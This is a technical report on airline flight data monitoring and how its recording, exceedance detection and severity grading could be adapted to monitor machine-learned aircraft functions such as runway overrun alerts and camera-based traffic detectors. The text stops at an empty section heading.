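# Airline flight data monitoring as a model for monitoring machine learning in aircraft

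## What airlines monitor, and what a learned aircraft function is

Flight data monitoring (FDM) is the routine analysis of data that aircraft record on ordinary flights. Airlines use it to find unsafe trends in flying, procedures and equipment before they lead to an accident, under agreements that protect crews from punishment. The practice began in the 1960s, and international standards have required it for large airliners since 2005. Regulators are now preparing to approve aircraft functions whose behaviour comes from machine learning, and they intend to ask for monitoring of these functions after approval. FDM is a natural model for this monitoring because airlines already use it to learn from uneventful flights.

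### Flight data monitoring

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides flight data monitoring (FDM) into four steps in its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025). The aircraft records parameters throughout the flight, each a quantity such as airspeed or flap position, sampled at a fixed rate. The airline routinely collects these recordings. Software on the ground searches them for deviations from operating procedures and for abnormal values. Safety staff then use the results to identify hazards, assess the risks and check that earlier remedies work.

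The steps form a loop, as the British regulator's *Flight Data Monitoring* (UK CAA, 2013) illustrates. An airline first measures how often hard landings, unstable approaches and rejected take-offs happen, to set a baseline. If a new procedure then brings descent rates at an airfield close to the level that triggers the ground-proximity warning, the airline decides whether it can accept the risk and, if it cannot, changes the procedure. It then keeps monitoring the airfield to confirm that descent rates have fallen and that nothing else there has become worse.

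Accident investigators also use recorded data, but they work backwards from a crash or serious incident. Their source is the flight data recorder (FDR), the mandatory crash-protected "black box", which in the 1990s typically held the last 25 hours of flight. Airlines use FDM to analyse large numbers of flights on which nothing went wrong. They often take the data from a separate quick access recorder (QAR), which lacks crash protection but is easy to read out.

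FDM also differs from pilots' reports of mishaps and near misses, which depend on someone noticing a problem and deciding to write it down. A 1997 US General Accounting Office report to Congress, reprinted with notes in Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998), concluded that flight data show what happened to the aircraft, while pilots' reports are more likely to explain why. Airlines want both kinds of information. Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) gives the example of a heavy landing, in which the crew's report gives the context, the recorder data describe the landing, and the maintenance report gives the result.

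### Origins

The United States made flight recorders mandatory in 1958. The first ones recorded six parameters: time, airspeed, heading, altitude, vertical acceleration and the time of radio transmissions. British engineers soon began using such recordings for purposes other than accident investigation. *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme* (Owen, 1971) reports on a programme that recorded and analysed civil operations between 1962 and 1969. The General Accounting Office also dates the British Airways programme, which the airline's predecessors started, to 1962. It says the purpose was to validate airworthiness criteria, the standards that an aircraft's design has to meet. FDM therefore began partly as a check on the assumptions behind the design rules, and the focus on how crews fly came later.

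In the late 1960s, Trans World Airlines began to examine a few approach and landing parameters whenever a recorder came in for maintenance. In *FOQA*, a 1999 talk, the British Airways captain Holtom said that an exceedance programme had analysed the flights of all the airline's pilots for 30 years. An exceedance is an event in which a parameter passes a set limit. All Nippon Airways started its programme in 1974, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority has helped airlines develop theirs since the 1970s.

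Concorde, a design outside the regulators' experience, is a close precedent for monitoring machine learning in aircraft. Ashford, of the authority's Airworthiness Division, described how the British and French authorities wrote an entirely new set of airworthiness requirements to match the aircraft's novel features. As part of certification, they specifically required the analysis of flight recorder data from service.

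American airlines adopted FDM later than airlines elsewhere. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study from the Flight Safety Foundation, which completed it in 1993 and coined the term "flight operational quality assurance" (FOQA), still the American name. In July 1995 the FAA began a three-year, $5.5 million demonstration project. It bought quick access recorders for 15 Boeing 737s each at Continental, United and US Airways. By the end of 1997 four American airlines had programmes, compared with about 33 elsewhere. The main obstacle was that airlines and pilots' unions feared the data might lead to enforcement action, press requests under freedom-of-information law, and lawsuits.

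The FAA's advisory circular *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) defined many of the terms used in the following sections, including event, routine operational measurement and gatekeeper, the person who can link data to a crew. Australia's regulator, CASA, still listed the circular as a reference in its *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025).

### Where it is mandatory

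The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the common minimum for flight data monitoring (FDM) in Annex 6 to its founding convention. ICAO's first provisions on FDM applied from November 2001. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, the standard for air transport aircraft over 27 tonnes dates from 1 January 2005.

ICAO's *Amendment 49 to Annex 6 Part I Related to FDAP* (2024), applicable since 28 November 2024, sets the current limits. An operator must have a programme for any aeroplane with a certificated take-off mass above 27,000 kg. From 1 January 2027 the duty also covers newly built aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 passenger seats. For other aeroplanes above 15,000 kg ICAO only recommends a programme; before the amendment its recommendation started at 20,000 kg. For a regional turboprop such as the ATR 72, which weighs about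 23,000 kg at take-off, ICAO recommends FDM on existing aircraft and will require it on new ones. These standards take effect through national law, and a state may notify ICAO that its own rules differ.

EU law requires FDM for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg in commercial air transport. It also requires FDM for helicopters on commercial offshore flights if they must carry a flight data recorder. In December 2025, EASA tightened the accompanying guidance and set minimum performance objectives for the main steps of a programme for the first time. The changes take effect two years after publication. Hong Kong has already adopted ICAO's new weight limits. Australia requires a programme for operators of certain aircraft and lets other operators choose whether to have one.

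In the United States, by contrast, programmes are voluntary under the FAA's circular. An operator that runs one needs FAA approval only if it wants its data protected from use in enforcement.

### Learned functions

Programmers write conventional avionics software line by line, and certification depends on tracing the code to stated requirements and testing that the software meets them. A learned function has no comparable code to inspect. Engineers collect examples, such as camera images in which someone has marked every aircraft, and an optimisation procedure adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the examples well enough. In *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article from the American Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Bas Gouverneur, head of the Swiss developer Daedalean, explained that there are too many weights for a person to trace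 how they affect the output.

Training ends before the aircraft flies. The networks in Daedalean's product are fixed, so they do not drift in operation, and the same input always produces the same output. Engineers test and validate any update before maintenance staff install it on the ground. AOPA reports that the FAA classes such a system as "machine-learned" rather than "machine-learning". Repeatability guarantees that the function will again pass any test it has already passed, but not that it will handle untested inputs correctly.

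Developers cannot test every possible input. A greyscale image of one million pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, can take 256^1,000,000 different forms. Developers therefore test a sample and use statistics to infer a limit on the failure rate. A function with failure probability *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the function passes all *n* tests, developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To claim fewer than one failure in 100,000 flight hours with the same confidence, they would need some 300,000 hours of failure-free testing.

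Even that much testing would support the claim only if the test flights resembled later service. Airports rebuild runways, airlines open routes, lenses age, and drones appear in airspace that had none when the developer collected its data. Three terms describe how service can differ from testing.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the range of input conditions for which engineers designed and tested a model. For a camera-based traffic detector, it might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 km and altitudes below 10,000 feet. Flying the detector at dusk would take it outside its ODD.

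An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested the model. It can occur well inside the ODD. For example, an aircraft flying at 3,000 feet on a clear afternoon might come upon a mass ascent of hot-air balloons. Light, visibility and altitude are all within limits, so a check of the ODD limits alone would miss the problem, but if the training images contained no balloons, the model has no sound basis for its output.

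Distribution shift is a change, over time or between places, in a model's inputs compared with its development data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned overrun alert misjudges 1 landing in 1,000 on dry runways and 1 in 50 on slippery ones. If 2 per cent of landings are on slippery runways, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 1.4 per 1,000. If the airline then adds winter destinations and the slippery share rises to 10 per cent, the rate roughly doubles to 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.02, or 2.9 per 1,000, although the model is the same and the engineers tested every kind of landing involved. Detecting such a shift requires data from many flights, whereas a single strange image may be visible in the data from one.

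### The runway overrun alert

The rest of this report uses two functions as examples. One is a runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS), which warns pilots that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. Crews have traditionally worked out their landing performance before arrival. Air Data News' *EASA approves runway overrun warning system for Embraer E2 jets* explains that a ROAAS repeats the assessment throughout the final approach because excessive speed, a tailwind, an unstable approach or a contaminated surface can use up the stopping margin.

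The inputs are mostly parameters that airliners already record: position, height, speed, flap setting and braking. The system also needs the runway's length and an estimate of its condition. The basic physics is simple. An aircraft that touches down at ground speed *v* and slows at a steady rate *a* rolls for a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 70 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 1,225 metres. A tailwind that adds 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) lengthens the roll by 181 metres, and a surface that halves the deceleration doubles the roll. The hard part is predicting the touchdown point and the deceleration, and a trained model could take over that part.

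The system alerts the pilots, who can respond before touchdown by abandoning the landing and going around, or on the runway by applying full braking and reverse thrust. British law, in UK CAA's *26.205 Runway overrun awareness and alerting systems*, requires the equipment on large commercial aeroplanes with a first certificate of airworthiness dated 1 January 2026 or later, and it must give alerts both in flight and on the ground. The regulator delayed this requirement through an exemption, UK CAA's *Delayed applicability of Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROASS) requirement 26.205(a)* (2025), which expired on 30 June 2026. EASA's *Reduction of runway excursions* (2018) had proposed a similar requirement to address runway excursions during landing.

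Overrun alerts are therefore certified products, but it is unclear whether any of them is a learned function. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported in July that EASA had approved Embraer's system after Brazil's regulator did. The article refers to "predictive algorithms", which could equally describe ordinary physics-based software or machine learning. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, written no later than March 2026, Dubois expected that EASA's first artificial intelligence (AI) applications might be in overrun alerting, with traffic detection next, within 12 months. There was no public report of an approved learned overrun alert by early December 2026, so the example is a conventional function, though a learned version may soon follow.

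### The camera-based traffic detector

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne, uses a camera on the aircraft to detect other traffic. A neural network picks out objects in the video that may occupy only a few pixels. The pilot receives an alert, looks for the object and turns away if necessary. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment and is particularly useful for finding things that do not transmit their position, such as birds, parachutes and some gliders. Ailumina Vista is the version for helicopters. The system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens, but it performs less well as visibility worsens, so Daedalean has been working to add infrared cameras and other sensors.

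Certification has taken longer than the company hoped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the expected date. By October 2025, PilotEye had passed two of the four audits in the parallel FAA and EASA process, and AOPA noted that no one had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Destinus has since bought Daedalean. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that the buyer would prioritize uncrewed aircraft. When it completed the purchase in January 2026, Destinus (2026) stated that the work on civil aviation would continue alongside defence. No report of a certificate for PilotEye or Ailumina Vista had appeared by early December 2026.

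EASA is also still developing the rules. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards separate AI requirements for each domain of aviation. It also reported that the new version of the agency's AI concept paper, released in June, extended the agency's work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and what the agency classes as advanced automation.

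The traffic detector is much harder to monitor than the overrun alert. Aircraft do not routinely record its camera images, and its first intended users are single pilots in light aircraft, far below the weights at which any of the rules above require FDM. There may therefore be no airline safety office to review the images even if someone recorded them. The overrun alert is meant for airliners that already have an FDM programme, and their recordings include most of its inputs.

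### What might carry over

FDM consists of recording, exceedance detection, fleet statistics, confidential review and corrective action. Airlines built it around crews and machinery whose proper behaviour could be specified in advance. An analyst can set a limit for descent rate on approach, for example. It is much less clear what limit would reveal that a network had missed a glider when the recording contains neither the image nor the glider's position. An airline can also correct problems by retraining its pilots or rewriting a procedure, but changing a certified model is the responsibility of the design approval holder, the company that holds the certificate for the design. The following sections examine which parts of the airline practice would work unchanged for learned functions, which would need new data or new duties, and which would not apply.

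## How flight data reach the analyst, and what a learned function would add

An airline can monitor only the data that its aircraft record and that reach the ground intact. Engineers built the recording chain for slowly changing numbers such as speed and flap position, not for images.

### From the sensor to the analyst

Airspeed data, for example, begin with pitot tubes on the outside of the aircraft, which sense the pressure of the oncoming air. An air data computer combines this pressure with other measurements to calculate the airspeed, then sends it out on a data bus, a digital link that several units can read. The cockpit displays, the autopilot and the flight data acquisition unit all take the value from the bus. The acquisition unit samples signals at set rates, converts analogue ones into digital numbers, and sends the data to the flight data recorder (FDR) and, through a second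 output, to the quick access recorder (QAR).

The acquisition unit packs the samples into a repeating frame. FAA's *Airworthiness and Operational Approval of Digital Flight Data Recorder Systems* (2010) describes the usual format. A frame consists of four one-second subframes. Each subframe contains a fixed number of 12-bit words, between 32 and 1,024, and normally starts with a pattern that lets software find its beginning. Airspeed might occupy the 37th word of every subframe, but nothing in the recording labels it as airspeed, so the analyst needs a separate document, the frame layout, which lists the bits that belong to each parameter.

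The analyst also needs a formula to convert the stored number, or count, into knots or degrees. For many parameters the formula is a straight line, value = *A*₀ + *A*₁ × count, with the two constants taken from calibration. The FAA requires a correlation of at least 0.99 between the measured and the converted values. A 12-bit word can take 4,096 values, so a roll angle between −180 and +180 degrees has a resolution of 360/4,096, or about 0.09 degrees.

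According to the FAA's 2004 circular, some QARs store more than 2,000 parameters, and the normal rate is one sample a second. They fit into 1,024 words because an on/off state needs only one bit, and because up to 16 slowly changing parameters can share one word, each recorded once every 64 seconds. Many recorders hold far less. In *QARs Evolve As Airlines Demand Quick Data Retrieval*, an executive at the recorder supplier Avionica told Aviation Week that most basic QARs mainly store the same data stream as the FDR. More elaborate models connect directly to many other buses.

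In 2004, mechanics typically collected flight data by removing a disk or memory card from the aircraft at a scheduled maintenance check, every 3 to 20 days, and the airline sent it to a central office. Wireless transfer was already possible, and the avionics supplier Teledyne Controls dates its first airline installation, which used the 2G mobile network, to 1999. Current recorders upload each flight soon after landing. Acron Aviation's *Flight Data Intelligence* gives a time of 15 minutes for a recorder that detects the landing and starts sending over 4G while the aircraft taxis in. Flight Data Technologies (2025), announcing the partnership behind this product, said that processing would also start automatically on landing.

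Transmission during the flight is at an earlier stage. NBAA's *Advances in Cloud Based FDR Tech Aim to Make Business Aviation Safer* describes a cloud service, developed by CGI, that stores data as an aircraft transmits them. The European Space Agency lists a similar near-real-time service as an ongoing project.

On the ground, replay software finds the start of each subframe, applies the frame layout, converts the counts and checks the quality of the data before it searches for events. These steps can be slow even when the data arrive quickly. Under guidance that EASA issued in December 2025, an airline should process at least 80 per cent of collected flights within 22 days, or before the same aircraft has made 10 more flights, whichever the airline prefers. It has the same amount of time to notice that an aircraft has stopped delivering data, and then 120 days to correct the fault. An aircraft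 could therefore fly for 142 days without delivering any data while its operator stayed within both limits. That delay may be tolerable for monitoring slow trends in how crews fly, but it is poorly suited to a learned function, because a software update can put the same fault into every aircraft of a fleet within days.

### How the data go wrong

Faults can begin at the sensor. In an example from the UK CAA, an accelerometer sticks and reads 1.3 g on a parked aircraft instead of 1.0 g. Small errors can also add up. *A Constant-Gain Equation-Error Framework for Airliner Aerodynamic Monitoring Using QAR Data* (2025) compared the aircraft's measured pitch angle with the angle found by summing its recorded pitch rate over time. The two differed significantly because the sum also accumulated the sensor's noise.

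Even when a sensor works, the recorded data can be wrong if the recorder takes its signal from the wrong place. Cockpit displays often smooth a value to make it easier to read, so a recorder that taps the display misses rapid movements. The UK CAA describes a kind of fault in which vertical acceleration passes through a unit that removes its fast components, erasing the peaks that reveal hard landings. Under an FAA rule dating from 2010, an airline that records filtered data for certain parameters, including flight control positions, must show that the values remain accurate even when the control moves as fast as it can. If they do not, the airline must record the original signal or prove that it can reconstruct it.

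Sampling can miss a short event. A recorder that takes one sample a second has a one-in-five chance of catching an acceleration peak that lasts 0.2 seconds. Some installations raise the apparent rate by interleaving, for example by sampling the left and right ailerons twice a second each and counting the result as four samples of "aileron". The FAA discourages this unless the recorder is short of capacity. An acquisition unit can also pick up a sample from the previous second, which leaves one pitch value in every second out of line with its neighbours.

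An outdated frame layout causes errors even when the recording is perfect. Suppose that new software in the acquisition unit moves pitch angle from one word to the next, and nobody updates the ground software. The analyst then sees some other parameter labelled as pitch, usually with absurd values. A small change in a conversion constant is harder to spot because every value remains plausible. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), written for offshore helicopters, therefore recommends software that can export the decoding information with a history of its changes.

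Data can also be lost between the acquisition unit and the storage medium. Many recorders first collect data in temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power fails. UK accident investigators found at least two cases in which important QAR parameters were missing because of buffers of up to 120 seconds. The UK CAA now recommends buffers of 10 seconds or less.

Analysts find many of these errors by comparing physically related parameters. In a level, coordinated turn at 30 degrees of bank, vertical acceleration should be 1/cos 30°, or about 1.15 g. When the aircraft lifts off, the nose should rise, the elevator should have moved, and the air/ground switch should change to "air" shortly afterwards. The FAA suggests checking that thrust reversers deploy only during the landing roll, that engine thrust falls almost to zero while the reversers move and rises again afterwards, and that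 the aircraft then slows sharply. It recommends this kind of check on FDR data at least every 18 months. Airlines can also compare QAR data with FDR data, or either with what someone on board observed.

Such comparisons work well for airspeed, which changes on every flight, but badly for signals that rarely change. If a fire warning reads "off" on 10,000 flights, there may have been no fire, or the wire to the recorder may be broken. Maintenance staff have to trigger the warning deliberately to find out. Overrun alerts are also rare, so an airline that wants to count them has to test that the recorder would register one.

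Cleaning the data can introduce errors. *PilotBench* (2026), a benchmark built from 38 hours of light-aircraft flights, shows the usual steps. Its developers aligned all channels to a time pulse from navigation satellites and resampled them to 10 values a second. They filled air data gaps longer than 0.8 seconds by repeating the last value, and discarded 1.7 per cent of the data, including moments when the inertial readings deviated too far from expected values. These steps are sensible for a benchmark but would be dangerous in a search for abnormal inputs, because a reading that looks like a recording error may be what caused the model's error. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on a computer replica of British airspace, notes that under EASA's machine-learning guidance, developers should account for cleaning errors as well as sensor errors. Its example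 is valid airspeed data removed by mistake. An airline that monitors a learned function should therefore keep the raw values and mark suspicious ones instead of deleting them.

### What the record would need for a learned function

An engineer judging a learned function has to reconstruct what inputs it received, what it calculated and what reached the pilots. The table lists eight signals that would make this possible. The list is a proposal based on the recording problems described above, and no standard prescribes it in this form.

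| Signal | Runway overrun alert | Camera-based traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model and runway database | Network and camera calibration |
| Inputs | Position, speed, height, flaps, braking; runway length and condition | Images, or summaries such as brightness and sharpness |
| Raw output | Predicted stopping point | Position and size of each candidate object in each image |
| Confidence score | Expected error of the prediction, if the model supplies one | Score of each candidate, including rejected ones |
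| Output after filtering | Alert condition once predictions agree for long enough | Tracks that link detections across images |
| On-board monitor status | Whether the inputs are present, consistent and within the ODD | Whether light, visibility and lens are within the ODD |
| Alert to the crew | Type, time and any suppression by a more urgent warning | Symbol or sound, time and display settings |
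| Common clock | Time of each input and prediction | Time of each image and of the aircraft's position |

The model version takes only one entry per flight, but the other recorded data are hard to interpret without it. The FAA warns airlines that when an event definition changes, trends that mix data from before and after the change are less useful. Changing the model has the same effect. During a gradual update, two aircraft of the same type may also give different alerts in identical conditions because one has the older version.

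The recorded inputs must be the values the function received. EASA points out that recorded data may come from a different source than the one a cockpit instrument uses. On an aircraft with two air data computers, for instance, the FAA requires the FDR to record airspeed from at least one. If the learned function uses the other and that one is faulty, the recording shows a normal airspeed and an alert with no apparent cause.

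An engineer who has the exact inputs and the right version of the fixed model can rerun it on the ground and reproduce its output. Ordinary flight data may be too coarse for this. If the function makes ten predictions a second and the recorder stores each input once a second, nine out of ten sets of inputs are missing. Rounding recorded values to 12 bits also matters when a prediction is close to the alert limit, because a tiny difference can decide whether there is an alert. Rerunning a function that combines successive inputs also requires the earlier ones. The raw output is therefore worth recording even when the inputs are available, so that the engineer can check the rerun against it.

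A network's raw output can show detections that the filtered output omits. Suppose a traffic detector suppresses false alarms by reporting an object only after the network finds it in five successive images, and the network repeatedly finds a glider in four images and loses it in the fifth. The pilot gets no alert, and the filtered record is empty, as if the network had never detected the glider. The raw record shows that the network detected it in four of every five images. An engineer who saw only the filtered record might retrain the network, while one who saw the raw record might relax the filter.

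Confidence scores help for the same reason, but only if the system keeps the candidates it rejected. A detector that discards everything below 0.5 keeps no record of an aircraft it scored at 0.45. The scores are also not necessarily probabilities, since a network may be right much less than nine times in ten when its score is 0.9. The airline can measure this only by comparing many recorded scores with what was really there.

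An on-board monitor is a separate program that checks the function while it runs. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) gives examples of such checks: the altitude must not be negative, a barometer must deliver between 9 and 11 readings a second, and two altitude sensors must not differ by more than a set amount. Schwenger argues that the monitor's output is valuable after a mission because ordinary logs leave out much of the data to save resources, whereas the monitor has already selected the data relevant to safety. The record should show which check failed and include a regular sign that the monitor is running, because otherwise a monitor that has stopped looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

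The alert the crew received needs its own entry in the recorded data, because a correct output from the learned function may never reach them. A more urgent warning may suppress it, or the pilot may have turned the volume down. EASA notes that recorders do not store everything the displays show.

Finally, all of these signals must be timed against a common clock. The FAA requires FDR data to agree in time to within one second, which is too loose for either function. The aircraft in the previous section touches down at 70 metres per second and slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it covers 69 metres in the first second. An analyst who combines its speed at touchdown with its position one second later will put the predicted stopping point 69 metres too far down the runway. The traffic detector processes 30 images in the same second. The satellite time pulse in *PilotBench* shows that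 accurate alignment is practical even on small aircraft.

### How much of this already exists

Aircraft already record much of the data needed to monitor the overrun alert. *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* (2025) used QAR data from nine Airbus A320s flown by the French airline Aigle Azur over two years. The recordings included altitude, airspeed, thrust, flap setting, landing gear, temperature, wind and runway elevation, typically at one to four samples a second. An airline would still have to add the function's predictions and internal states, and the runway length and surface condition it assumed.

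These additions take up little space. Twenty values, each recorded four times a second, need 80 words a second, which is about 8 per cent of a 1,024-word subframe and less than one megabyte in two hours. The practical difficulty is that the maker of the function has to send its internal values to a bus that the recorder can read, and someone has to reserve words for them in the frame and update the layout on the ground. A manufacturer can do this cheaply while designing the system, but doing it later means modifying aircraft already in service.

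Almost none of the recording that the traffic detector needs is in place yet. Small aircraft can carry the necessary equipment. The PilotBench flights used a Diamond DA40 and a Cessna 172, and the lightest wireless recorder in Flight Data Technologies' *WQAR (uQAR) Wireless Quick Access Recorder* weighs 100 grams. But that recorder has only 16 gigabytes of storage, which is ample for flight parameters but very little for video.

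A two-hour flight shows the difference. For 2,000 parameters, each with one 12-bit sample a second, the volume is:

2,000 × 12 bits × 7,200 seconds = 172.8 million bits, or about 22 megabytes.

Uncompressed colour video has three bytes per pixel. At 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 images a second, the same flight produces:

1,920 × 1,080 × 3 bytes × 30 × 7,200 seconds = about 1.3 terabytes.

The video is about 62,000 times larger. A 16-gigabyte recorder could hold the parameters of about 740 such flights, but only 86 seconds of the video. One flight's parameters would take 9 seconds to send over a mobile connection of 20 megabits a second, and its video would take more than six days.

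Ordinary video compression, at 10 megabits a second, would shrink the two-hour file to 9 gigabytes. But it would do so by discarding fine detail, such as a distant aircraft that covers only a few pixels. A person watching the video could still see the weather, the terrain and any nearby traffic, but an engineer could not rely on it to reproduce what the network had calculated in flight.

The practical compromise is to record outputs and summaries on every flight, and full images only around selected moments. Recording 20 four-byte numbers for each image would add about 17 megabytes in two hours, less than the flight parameters themselves. A memory buffer could hold the latest ten seconds of video and save them after an alert, a monitor warning or a button press by the pilot. Five such clips would take up about 9 gigabytes, which would fit on the small recorder and take about an hour to send.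 This method has a known weakness in airline monitoring: UK CAA cautions that when an aircraft keeps only a snapshot of an event, the analyst loses what happened before and after it. EASA therefore wants the complete raw flight data even from aircraft that analyse them on board, which is practical for parameters but not for video. An aircraft that the traffic detector misses also triggers no recording, so the system should save images at random times as well. One a minute would add only 0.7 gigabytes and would give engineers a sample that does not depend on what the network detected.

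## How exceedance detection works

After ground software decodes a flight's recording, it searches the data for events. Each event's definition specifies the part of the flight to examine, the condition the parameters must meet and for how long. The FAA's 2004 circular lists about 60 definitions for airlines to start from, ranging from too much engine power on the ground to a hard landing, and leaves most of the limits for the airline to set.

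### The algorithm

The steps are much the same for every event. In pseudocode, a search for high descent rates on approach looks like this:

```
for each flight:
    find the approach phase
    height = altitude - altitude at touchdown
    for each unbroken run of approach samples in which
            50 ft < height < 1,000 ft
            and descent rate > 1,000 ft/min:
        if the run lasts at least 3 seconds:
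            level = severity of the highest descent rate in the run
            store time, level and a snapshot of other parameters
for each stored event:
    an analyst marks it valid or invalid
```

The FAA gives 1,000 feet per minute as an example limit for an approach. Its definition of a high descent rate also requires a minimum duration and a height range but gives no figures for them, so the 3 seconds and the two heights used here are invented.

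The phase of flight determines where the software searches. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), a good-practice guide from a voluntary forum of European operators, calls this the "search window" and notes that a narrow window speeds up processing. A mistake in identifying the phase affects everything that follows. For example, if the software recognises a flight only once the aircraft is airborne, it may never find a rejected take-off. The FAA wrote its definitions to work without phases, using conditions such as "in the air" and "below 1,000 feet".

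Many conditions depend on values that no sensor measures, such as height above the runway. Because the software has the whole flight, it can calculate this height by subtracting the altitude recorded at touchdown from every earlier altitude. If the aircraft does not record descent rate, the software can estimate it from the difference between successive altitudes. This estimate is coarse. If altitude is stored in whole feet once a second, the calculated rate can change only in steps of 60 feet per minute. The estimate also depends on which altimeter is used. EOFDM shows the reading from a helicopter's radio altimeter, which measures the distance to whatever is directly below, jumping as the aircraft crosses the edge of an offshore landing deck. A descent rate calculated from that signal would be badly wrong just before landing.

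Some conditions are a single limit, but CASA notes that most combine several. For example, the FAA's definition of a high-speed rejected take-off requires airspeed to pass a set value without reaching the decision speed, above which the crew would normally continue. Engine speed must also stay high for some seconds and then drop within the next 60 seconds. Combining conditions also guards against faulty signals. An airline can count a terrain alert only if both the spoken warning and the warning light were on.

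The minimum duration, which EOFDM calls the confirmation time, stops a single bad sample or a momentary deviation from raising an event.

### A high descent rate on approach

An aircraft flying a standard 3-degree glide path at a ground speed of 140 knots descends at about 740 feet per minute. In the invented series below, a crew that is too high descends faster to regain the path. The recorder takes one sample a second, and each sample counts as one second.

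| Second | Height above touchdown (ft) | Descent rate (ft/min) | Above 1,000 ft/min? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,045 | 940 | No |
| 1 | 1,029 | 1,020 | Yes |
| 2 | 1,011 | 1,080 | Yes |
| 3 | 993 | 1,140 | Yes |
| 4 | 974 | 1,110 | Yes |
| 5 | 956 | 1,040 | Yes |
| 6 | 939 | 960 | No |
| 7 | 924 | 890 | No |
| 8 | 906 | 1,210 | Yes |
| 9 | 889 | 870 | No |
| 10 | 875 | 850 | No |

Six samples exceed the limit, five in a row from second 1 to second 5 and one at second 8. The number of events depends on the other two settings.

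| Height window | Minimum 1 second | Minimum 3 seconds | Minimum 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1,500 ft | 2 events | 1 event | 1 event |
| 50 to 1,000 ft | 2 events | 1 event | None |
| 50 to 500 ft | None | None | None |

The window that ends at 1,000 feet excludes the first two samples of the run. The remaining three seconds meet a 3-second minimum but not a 5-second one. If the crew had flown the same descent 40 feet lower, all five samples would have fallen inside the window and the 5-second definition would have raised an event.

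The sample at second 8 has the highest descent rate in the series, and only a 1-second minimum catches it. It might be a gust or a recording error, and an analyst can find out which by checking the vertical acceleration. To go from 890 to 1,210 feet per minute in one second, the aircraft must accelerate downwards at about 0.17 g, so the accelerometer readings should average about 0.83 g during that second and about 1.18 g during the next, as the descent slows again. If they stay at 1.0 g throughout, the recorded descent rate is wrong.

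### Severity levels

An airline usually sets two or more limits for the same event, so that it can count small deviations and investigate large ones. In the FAA's example, an airline might track how often bank angle exceeds 45 degrees, and at 60 degrees also investigate the flight in detail or contact the crew through the gatekeeper. In the UK CAA's example, an airline whose procedures require crews to extend landing flaps and gear by 1,000 feet can set limits for late extension at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet.

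Levels are useful for comparing different kinds of event only if they mean the same thing for each. EOFDM suggests a scale from 0 to 3 and illustrates it with descents. Level 0 is a brief, limited exceedance of the recommended descent rate. At level 1 the terrain warning system gives a "sink rate" alert, and at level 2 it gives a "pull up" alert. At level 3 there is a "pull up" alert and the aircraft also comes closer to the ground than a set height, which counts as a near collision.

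The way the software assigns the level can distort it. Suppose the airline in the example sets its levels at 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 feet per minute, grades each event by its highest value and uses a minimum duration of 1 second. The single sample at second 8 then gets a higher level than the five-second descent before it. Requiring the aircraft to exceed each level's limit for a minimum time would avoid this.

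Severity also differs from risk. The software calculates severity from the recording alone, whereas EOFDM wants an analyst to judge risk from the full context, including weather, traffic and crew reports. The UK CAA gives the example of a long landing after a hurried approach that does not end in an overrun because the runway offers good braking. On a slippery runway, the same landing could have ended in an overrun. For the overrun alert, a count of severe events would therefore not measure how many aircraft nearly overran the runway.

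### Where the limits come from

The firmest limits come from the aircraft's manuals, such as the maximum speeds for flaps and tyres. The tail-strike limit follows from geometry, as the pitch angle at which the tail would touch the ground with the landing gear compressed. Even with a fixed limit, the airline has to decide whether to set its detection threshold above or below it. EOFDM gives the example of an aircraft with a manufacturer's hard-landing limit of 2.1 g. Thresholds below 2.1 g show how close landings come to the limit, while thresholds above it detect only landings that already require maintenance action and may have damaged the aircraft.

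Other limits, such as the height by which an approach must be stable, come from the airline's own procedures. Where neither the manuals nor the procedures give a figure, EOFDM suggests setting the limit at the edge of the normal range for the airline's flights. This is practical, but it treats whatever most crews do as acceptable.

Someone also has to judge how dangerous a deviation is. The UK CAA considers even a subjective estimate useful and suggests comparing the risk of other events with that of a ground-proximity warning. In its illustrative rule of thumb, a 50-degree bank at 400 feet is as risky as such a warning, and a 30-degree bank at 5,000 feet is a tenth as risky.

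The regulators differ on how close the first limit should be to the procedure. In the UK CAA's guidance, the lowest level for late landing configuration is the 1,000 feet set by the company's procedure. CASA recommends a buffer so that minor deviations don't trigger events, partly because pilots who know the limits may fly to avoid events instead of following procedures. An airline can partly combine these approaches by counting events at the lowest level without following up individual flights.

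### Tuning and false events

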